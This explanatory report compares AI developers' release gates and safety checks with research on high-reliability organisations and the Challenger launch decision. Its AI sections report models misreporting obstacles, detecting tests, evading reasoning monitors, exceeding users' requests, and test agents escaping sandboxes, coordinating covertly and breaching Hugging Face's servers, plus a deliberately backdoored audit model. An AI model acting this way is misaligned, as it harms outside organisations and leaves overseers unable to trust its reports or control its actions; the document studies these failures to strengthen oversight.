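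Comparing a model with its predecessor also works only if the predecessor was acceptable. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary coding and worse in situations that invite an attack, but together they leave it uncertain whether "no worse than GPT-6 Astra" is an acceptable standard.

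### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The card has a section on "blocker deception", which appears to be OpenAI's name for this problem. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written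 reasoning.

OpenAI shelved one model partly because it reported its work less honestly than GPT-6 Astra, and seven weeks later released another that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one aspect of honest reporting. The two decisions may be consistent, since the second regression could have been much smaller and OpenAI had expanded its monitoring for misbehaviour in the meantime. But the company does not seem to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the scores a model needs to pass, so outsiders cannot tell whether the released model met a standard that the shelved one had missed, or whether OpenAI had changed the standard.

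*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review from ten days after the launch, found that the model was very intelligent but often did more than users had asked, and that most of the feedback was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged when the models came out that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". Neither comment measures how often the model exceeds its authority.

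OpenAI held back only the most capable model of the 6.1 generation, so its hold was also narrower than headlines about a cancelled release suggest. The cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was already on sale when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compared it with GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a capability, whereas OpenAI's two decisions had concerned a model's conduct. After staff began using an early version on February 24, testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because an attacker could use the model to do the same, Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it for cybersecurity.

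Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Under the policy, the company assessed the risks from biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. It expected the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It discussed hacking in a separate part of the system card. The policy alone would apparently have permitted a general release.

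There were good arguments for a wider release. The limited release left most defenders without a model that could have found their weak points before an attacker did. Mythos Preview was also the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained, by nearly every measure it had. However, the model's rare misbehaviour could be serious, and Anthropic discovered late that oversights in its evaluations might have led it to underestimate the model. Good behaviour also does little to address concerns about what a malicious user will ask for.

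By limiting the release, Anthropic avoided the choice OpenAI had set itself with GPT-4o, which was to release the model to everyone or to no one. Companies that maintain widely used software could fix flaws that would otherwise have endangered their customers, and Anthropic gained time to develop safeguards. It is unclear whether two months was the right delay before the public release of Claude Fable 5, because the attacks it prevented and the flaws that defenders missed are both hard to count.

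This case supports the developers' argument for discretion, but it also shows how little the written policy protected the public. Anthropic could have sold the model to anyone without breaking its rules. The people who chose caution were free to decide otherwise, and the system card does not name them.

### What these cases cannot show

Both companies that held a model back could point to test results. OpenAI's staff had only their impression of GPT-4o, and its figures were good. Meta's safety staff, if the court documents are right, gave a clear warning that the company's leaders did not accept. A warning may be more likely to stop a launch once somebody has turned it into a measurement, but both holds also came in 2026, when the models were more dangerous and the public was paying more attention. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations.

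These cases are also an unrepresentative sample. People learned about the GPT-4o update because hundreds of millions of them could use it, and about Meta's rules because Reuters obtained the document. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own holds. Other cases usually stay private. If a tester finds a fault and engineers fix it a week before launch, nobody outside the company hears about it. Outsiders also don't hear about warnings that managers ignored without any harm following, though they would need to count those warnings to know how seriously to take a tester's concerns.

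A gate's catch rate is the share of seriously faulty releases that it stops. If we assume, generously, that both holds were correct and that all four cases are comparable, the gates stopped two faulty releases and missed two, a catch rate of 50%. But the public record could be missing catches that nobody announced or faults that reached users unnoticed, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Another 16 catches would raise it to 90% (18 out of 20), while another 16 missed faults would lower it to 10% (2 out of 20).

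Unnecessary decisions to hold back a model are just as hard to count. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can show from its use that it would have been harmless. A company that holds back a safe model may even gain a reputation for caution, and its critics cannot prove that the delay was unnecessary.

Developers could narrow this uncertainty by recording every warning raised before a launch, including those that proved groundless, along with what they did about it and what happened later. They could also give reviewers a model with a deliberate fault, such as a tendency to flatter, and measure how often they object. Until developers publish such figures, readers can compare the four decisions only on what the companies, reporters and litigants have chosen to disclose.

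| | GPT-4o update | Meta's chatbot rules | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | Reported in August 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| The warning | The model's behaviour felt slightly off | AI companions were capable of sexual interactions with minors | The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software | The model was less honest about its work and exceeded its authorisation |
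| Who held it | Some expert testers | Safety staff, according to court documents | Anthropic's own testers | OpenAI's safety staff |
| Evidence on the other side | Good automated tests and a favourable user trial | Not public | Value to defenders; low risk under the scaling policy | Better at finishing difficult tasks |
| Who decided | OpenAI, which names nobody | Several departments approved the rules; Zuckerberg approved minors' access, according to court documents | Anthropic, which names nobody | OpenAI, which names nobody |
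| What followed | OpenAI launched it and withdrew it within days | Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked, and later paused teenagers' access to AI characters | Anthropic widened access, then released a model with more safeguards | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later |

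## Checks that were skipped, came late or did not apply

When OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update, it knew that some of its testers were uneasy. Sometimes decision-makers have no such warning to consider, because staff skipped the check, finished it too late or followed rules that covered only public launches. The fix depends on which of these happened. For example, giving staff more time helps if they rushed a test, but not if no rule required them to test the change.

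### Bing in India and GPT-4o in 2024

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After looking again, it confirmed that they had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

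OpenAI's own directors also found out late. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee told one of them about the trial in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which management had not mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Sam Altman told the directors around then that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found approval for only one.

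Search engineers run small trials all the time and may not have thought of this one as a release. Neither company seems to have explained how the omission happened or what it has changed since. Microsoft already had the model, so the rule worked only if its staff followed it. A system that blocked outside users from a new model until the safety board entered its approval would have been more reliable.

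The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but that this was not the best way to work and the company was rethinking it.

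The Wall Street Journal reported that a further analysis done after the launch found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published system card rated persuasion as a medium risk, which its rules at the time permitted. The public record therefore doesn't establish that a slower process would have stopped the release.

Shorter testing left less time to find problems that emerge slowly. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, and quoted a tester who said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI has since built more automated tests that can keep up with frequent launches. These save time on known dangers, but people still need time to look for dangers that the tests don't cover.

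### Errors that Anthropic found late

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that while developing Claude Mythos Preview, the company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It found some of them late in the evaluation, and until then it had been at risk of trusting the model's written reasoning too much and underestimating the model's abilities.

One of the training errors shows how such a mistake can weaken a later check. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of bad intent. If training rewards a model for how this reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that reassures the reader. Anthropic therefore tries to hide the reasoning from the programs that score the model's work. A technical error let some of those programs see it in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all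 in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already generally available when Anthropic published the report.

Anthropic does not know how much this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. It judged the danger small partly because the model was still bad at keeping secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task while writing long passages of reasoning, and it escaped notice about 4% of the time. Earlier models had almost never managed it. The test is useful evidence because it measures the ability that the error might have strengthened, although the rise is in the wrong direction. Anthropic also had evidence from monitored use by its own staff, which does not depend on artificial tests. It concluded that the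 errors did not pose significant safety risks at this level of capability, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

OpenAI has made a similar mistake and investigated the consequences. *A review of investigating the consequences of accidentally...*, a post on LessWrong, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake had raised about deploying the affected models. Part of the remaining concern was that the models might have learned to leave worrying goals out of their written reasoning, which the reviewer tentatively gave a 3% chance. If they had, OpenAI would have lost a warning sign without knowing it, and could not have recovered it by reading the reasoning later.

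### The 24-hour review

Anthropic introduced its 24-hour review because it saw how capable Mythos Preview was becoming during training. Until then, staff could start using a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model might damage the company's systems, so for one day it gave only a small test group access and kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code, where it could act on those systems.

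Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran their assessments in parallel. They gave the model a week's worth of real prompts from the company's coding work. They also pressed it to steal its own weights, and it refused. They noticed that it sometimes made up steps in its work and was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without alerting a monitor. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation before lifting the block.

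Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in the internal use that followed, nearly all involving early versions. Besides the difficulty of imitating long working sessions, it gives two reasons why the review was likely to miss them. Few people used the model, so it was tried in far fewer situations than it would be in ordinary work, and the team had only a day, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

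A longer review would help with the second problem but not the first. The company could instead widen access in steps, for example from 10 people to 100 and then to everyone, so that the model is tried on more kinds of work while the rollout is still easy to stop. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models and run more of the tests inside the tools its staff use. It also changed the model's training, adding exercises that penalise destructive shortcuts and attempts to gain extra permissions.

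Anthropic has also tested its audits with deliberately faulty models. The audits caught the faulty models in the first three exercises. In the fourth and latest, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only under particular conditions, and the audit failed to detect it. Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's everyday work did detect the harmful behaviour. A company that relied only on an audit before use would have missed it.

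OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that can work on one problem for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though this somewhat hindered its own research. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought it a bad sign that such a step should count as good news.

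### When did Anthropic have to publish?

Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview's risks on April 7, 2026, the day it announced the model. By then, some outside partners had apparently been using the model for weeks. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly deployed" a significantly more capable model. Critics argued that giving the model to partners counted as public deployment, which would mean Anthropic had published late.

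The policy didn't define public deployment. In ordinary English, a model that only invited companies can use is hardly public, and one commenter defended Anthropic on this ground. But Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, and it still cited the public-deployment rule when it explained why it was publishing. The critics replied that if an announcement to selected organisations triggered the rule, earlier access for similar organisations should have triggered it too. The commenter thought the explanation might be text left over from an earlier system card. Anthropic does not seem to have answered the criticism publicly.

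It is unclear whether the 30-day publication limit for internal models had started to run for Mythos Preview. Staff had been using the model for 42 days by April 7, but the limit runs only from when Anthropic determines that a model poses significant added risks. Anthropic rated one kind of risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not be significant in the policy's sense. The policy also set no deadline for making the determination, so a company could postpone publication by delaying that determination.

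The case for a breach, based on the wording alone, is plausible but not conclusive. The delay also mattered in practice because Anthropic had shared some early versions with outside pilot users, and all the severe incidents involved early versions. Those users had the most immediate need for the assessment. Anthropic may have warned them privately, and it reports that the small pilot with outside partners produced no serious incidents. To prevent this from happening again, the policy could require a risk discussion before anyone outside the company gets access, and a determination before staff get it.

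### Grok and changes that are not releases

A developer can change how a chatbot behaves without changing its model by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before it answers. The edit can take minutes, and a release check that applies only to new models will not cover it.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review process. The company promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had received some warning in February, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading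 misinformation. xAI reversed that change after users noticed it.

In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI traced this to an update of the software that supplies the bot's instructions, and stressed that the underlying model was not the cause. For 16 hours, the instructions told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Some of its replies to extremist posts were also extremist. xAI removed the old code responsible and reworked the system.

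The May repairs were meant to stop a rogue employee, but xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. A second person's approval achieves little if neither person tries out the change. The error looks avoidable, because running the new instructions on a few hundred real posts, including some hateful ones, would have taken little time and would probably have exposed the problem. xAI hasn't said whether anyone ran such a test. It would be better to review any change that could noticeably alter what users see, and to test more when the change would reach more people.

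### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious failure outside a release gate came from a safety test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models on isolated virtual computers and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, separate copies of the models each working on its own task, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

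OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but they had found a shared software service where they could leave each other messages. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of those the agents discussed. Instead of giving up, agents looked for answers outside the test. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would require more, so they continued an intrusion that could not raise their scores.

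OpenAI's technical report on the incident says they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It also records several occasions when OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message system, and some forbidden internet access | Those who led the response in July did not know of the message system |
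| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to the hacking test and the agents' messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about suspicious use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

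The Hugging Face breach took place between July 11 and 13, after three of these four occasions. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to the cause.

No release decision could have prevented this harm. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold. The purpose of the hacking test was to determine what safeguards a model would need before release, so the harm came from gathering evidence for a release decision.

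OpenAI had good reason to remove the filters that block hacking, since they would have prevented it from measuring how well the models hack. It had much less reason to leave the tests unmonitored, because a monitor that only alerts people does not lower a model's score. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods knowing what had happened.

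The error was avoidable in the sense used here. Employees had seen the messages and the internet access in May, and responders had connected the messages to the test in June, but the people in charge on July 5 did not understand the significance of these signs. Hacking alerts are also easy to dismiss during a hacking test, since the models are doing roughly what the testers asked. OpenAI also had a public example from its competitor Anthropic, which had reported in April that Mythos Preview occasionally got around network restrictions during training and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut, succeeding in about 0.01% of episodes. Knowing this did not fully protect Anthropic, which disclosed in July, according to CBS News, that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

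### OpenAI's rules for training and testing

OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It had the security firm CrowdStrike check its findings and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2026).

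OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it extended this requirement to all tool use. A serious alert pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This 30-minute rule may be the most valuable fix because, when nobody is sure, it requires responders to have a reason to let a test continue. In June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule will work only if false alarms are rare enough that staff don't get used to dismissing them.

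OpenAI also plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. It is building tools that can halt many tests at once, and wants tests to stop automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Naming someone to approve restarts would address the July 7 decision to resume hacking tests before leaders understood what the agents had been doing. Much of this was still in development when OpenAI published the report in August.

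Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, though the breach had shown how urgent they were. The company was also preparing for Astra, so it's hard to say how much it would have done without the breach.

After containment failed again and another model reached the internet, OpenAI stopped far more of its own work than it had before. This halt, which lasted 11 days in September, was an early test of the repairs.

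### Models that help to test themselves

A check can also be unreliable because the model under test helped to build it, even when the check is done on time and under the right rules. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. A misaligned model in that position could make itself look safer or less capable than it was.

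Anthropic considered this risk small because its assessments suggested that Opus 4.6 had no coherent dangerous goals and only a limited ability to act in secret. This argument is partly circular, since some of those assessments may have run on software that the model had helped to fix, but Anthropic also had evidence from its staff's everyday use of the model. The company warned that the problem would grow as models improved, because hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

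Even if a model is not hostile, a bug that marks its correct answers as wrong makes it look less capable, and people in a hurry may welcome a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. While testing Mythos Preview on a set of hacking challenges, Anthropic found that its software had marked some successful answers as failures, so its new figures may not match those it published earlier. Anthropic did not say who or what had introduced the mistake.

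Anthropic has continued to use its models in this way because people could not read all the material. Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's training and rated how worrying each one was. Researchers then read selected summaries and records. Because one Claude model might overlook another's misbehaviour, through collusion or a shared blind spot, Anthropic's researchers also spent tens of hours reading records themselves. They chose a substantial minority of these records at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important cases that the automated scoring had missed, and no signs of tampering.

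Random samples reveal common mistakes but often miss rare ones. If a grader wrongly clears one record in 10,000, someone who reads 300 at random has about a 3% chance of seeing an example. Anthropic also set up situations in which a misaligned model might ignore misconduct by another copy of itself, and saw nothing of concern. But it ran few trials, the scenarios were probably not very realistic, and Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. A developer could get more independent evidence by having another company's model grade a sample of the same records, and by requiring an engineer who understands the test to approve every change a model makes to it.

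## What research on high-reliability organisations found

High-reliability organisations do dangerous work every day for decades and hardly ever have a serious accident. Much of what researchers know about them began with a project at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1980s. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American air traffic control, the US Navy's aircraft carriers and the power grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. The grid included the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station, according to The Field Guide's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a later paper from the project.

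Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts watched ordinary work instead of reconstructing accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes how they followed two aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. They talked to sailors of every rank.

Aircraft carriers puzzled Rochlin and colleagues because a carrier replaces almost its whole crew every 40 months or so, while air traffic controllers and grid operators have long training and stable teams. They came to think that the turnover helped, because nearly everyone on board was teaching or learning something, and newcomers questioned routines that a settled crew would have stopped noticing. But it helped only when the crew had enough practice. When the Navy cut one ship's training by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training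 during a difficult exercise, and the risks were visibly higher.

### One landing on a carrier deck

A jet landing on a carrier catches a cable with its tailhook, and an engine below deck brakes the cable. Crews set four of these engines by hand for each aircraft's weight and speed. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook out, and one that is too light can let the jet roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

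When a jet approaches, four teams in separate compartments set the engines, and people in two other parts of the ship repeat the settings. Up to a dozen people may be listening. Experienced listeners don't follow every word, but they react almost instantly to anything that differs from the routine.

If the settings are right but a young sailor, the lowest-ranking person on deck, sees a loose tool that nobody else knows about, he must stop the landing at once, without asking anyone. The jet then flies round and tries again. His superiors may criticise his judgement later, but they will not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right.

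Each of these arrangements depends on the others. A dozen extra observers are little use if the one who notices a problem has to find an officer before stopping the landing. Letting anyone stop a landing would cause chaos if people often did it for poor reasons, so the sailors need training to recognise a real problem. The formal hierarchy remains, but officers from different units argue out the next day's flying among themselves, and a superior decides only when they reach an impasse.

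By April 1987, the Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, which took about a million engine settings. The ship had no record of a wrong setting that cost an aircraft. Experienced staff guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one serious error per million settings. This figure covers only one kind of error and rests partly on memory. The Navy kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody can say whether the listeners caught thousands of mistakes or almost none.

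### The five principles

In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld shifted their focus from how these organisations are structured to what their members pay attention to, according to The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*. Weick and Sutcliffe later popularised the resulting five principles in a book for managers. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a US government agency's guide for hospitals, defines each principle, and the carrier studies provide an example of each.

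| Principle | Meaning | A practice on the carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a near miss as a sign of what could go wrong, never as proof of safety | Written guidelines serve as a record of past errors and forbid actions that have ended badly |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look for underlying causes instead of accepting the obvious explanation | New officers challenge standard procedures and veteran petty officers defend them, so the details get repeated scrutiny |
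| Sensitivity to operations | Know what is happening now, beyond one's own task | Many people monitor the same radio channels for anything unusual |
| Commitment to resilience | Assume that something will fail, and prepare to recover | Officers learn several jobs, so they can take over one that isn't theirs |
| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most about the situation decide, whatever their rank | The lowest-ranked sailor on deck can suspend flying |

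The practices in the last column are easier to check than the principles. An inspector can find out whether officers punished the last sailor who stopped a landing, but will find it much harder to tell whether an organisation is preoccupied with failure, as almost any organisation will claim to be.

### Perrow's case that some accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already reached a gloomier conclusion from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

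Perrow's normal accident theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to respond. In these systems, a few small failures can combine into a disaster before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

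Perrow thought better management would not solve the problem, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow a central plan without delay. Adding safety devices may not help either, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

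The Berkeley researchers could answer that aircraft carriers manage both hierarchy and local judgement by switching between them as circumstances change. This refutes Perrow only if a carrier is the kind of system he meant.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that ought to favour the optimists, because the armed forces had money, discipline, many backups and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war.

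Scott Sagan found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

A crash in January 1968 supports Perrow's point about backups. A bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs was circling near an early-warning radar base at Thule, in Greenland, so that commanders could tell whether a sudden loss of contact with the base meant an attack or a broken line. A fire broke out on board and the bomber crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base, or a bomb had exploded, the backup aircraft might have caused what looked like an attack.

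Sagan judged that normal accident theory explained this history better. He added that organisations often learn little from near misses, because the people involved have reasons to hide them or describe them as successes. But none of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear explosion or a war, and a supporter of the Berkeley view can cite the officer on the runway as evidence that the system worked. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's near misses can be read as luck or as robust defences. His evidence that people concealed and reinterpreted them is harder to reconcile with the Berkeley view, in which learning from near misses is central.

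### Leveson's criticism of both sides

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who objects to safety cases, thinks both theories rest on vague definitions. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners have very few accidents. He put manufacturing at the safer end of his chart, but oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by how often it had accidents, which would make his theory circular.

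Leveson and colleagues argue that the organisations the Berkeley researchers studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a controller's mistake. A carrier in peacetime can usually delay or divert its aircraft. If that is right, these organisations do not refute Perrow's theory, and the main lesson from them may be to design systems with more slack.

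They also distinguish reliability from safety. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 even though every component did what its designers had specified. As engineers expected, the legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded, but the software mistook it for a touchdown and shut off the engines. Checking each part more carefully would not have helped, because the fault lay in how the parts interacted.

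They note that the sailor's right to stop a landing only lets him choose a state that is nearly always safe, so he doesn't need to know what the rest of the fleet is doing. At a busy airport, stopping a landing can be dangerous, and pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. An organisation should therefore check that stopping is safe before it gives everyone the power to stop something.

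Leveson's group used her own method to model NASA's plans to return to the Moon. In the model, rushing development greatly reduced safety but shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because it caused so much rework. This was not measured on a real project, but it suggests that the trade-off between speed and safety can be smaller than managers believe.

### The decision to launch Challenger

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. The joint never worked as its designers intended. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the flaw, then failed to fix it and finally accepted it as a risk. In 1985, after gas got past the first ring in a joint and eroded the second, NASA placed a formal constraint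 on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row.

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). Cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly. On the coldest launch so far, when the rubber sealing rings were at 53°F (12°C), a lot of black soot had blown past the first seal. At 8:45 that evening, 34 people in three places joined a conference call. Engineer Roger Boisjoly explained the danger, and Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

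NASA's managers questioned whether cold could be the cause, since soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when they asked him to. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, which might ground the shuttle until April.

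At about 10:30, Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said management had to decide and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol said the evidence was inconclusive and recommended a launch. NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

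Lund later told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove this, and nobody could have proved that a launch at 26°F was safe, because the evidence on cold came from very few flights. The decision therefore depended on which side had to prove its case.

Mulloy had some evidence for his position. He knew of tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, although in a test rig and not in a real joint. Scientists are right to ask for more than a suspicious pattern in a handful of cases before they accept that cold causes leaks. But people deciding whether to launch also have to consider the consequences of being wrong, and earlier that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

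The error was also avoidable in the sense used here, because people in the organisation had the information and did not pass it on. The three officials with the most authority over the launch never heard that Thiokol had objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It was also surprised that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Boisjoly knew as much about the seals as anyone on the call, but unlike the sailor on the carrier, he could only advise. He told the commission that he accepted management's right to decide.

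### How NASA came to accept the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined three of the most disputed decisions in the shuttle's history and found that the people involved had followed NASA's rules, according to a passage of hers quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The waivers, for example, were a formal procedure. She had expected to find that managers broke the rules under pressure.

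Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The design did not allow for damage to the O-rings. When engineers first found a damaged one, they analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage and approved the next flight. That decision became a precedent, and people came to expect similar damage. When somewhat worse damage did no harm, they widened the range they considered normal. Each step looked reasonable, and nobody had to decide to accept the whole change at once.

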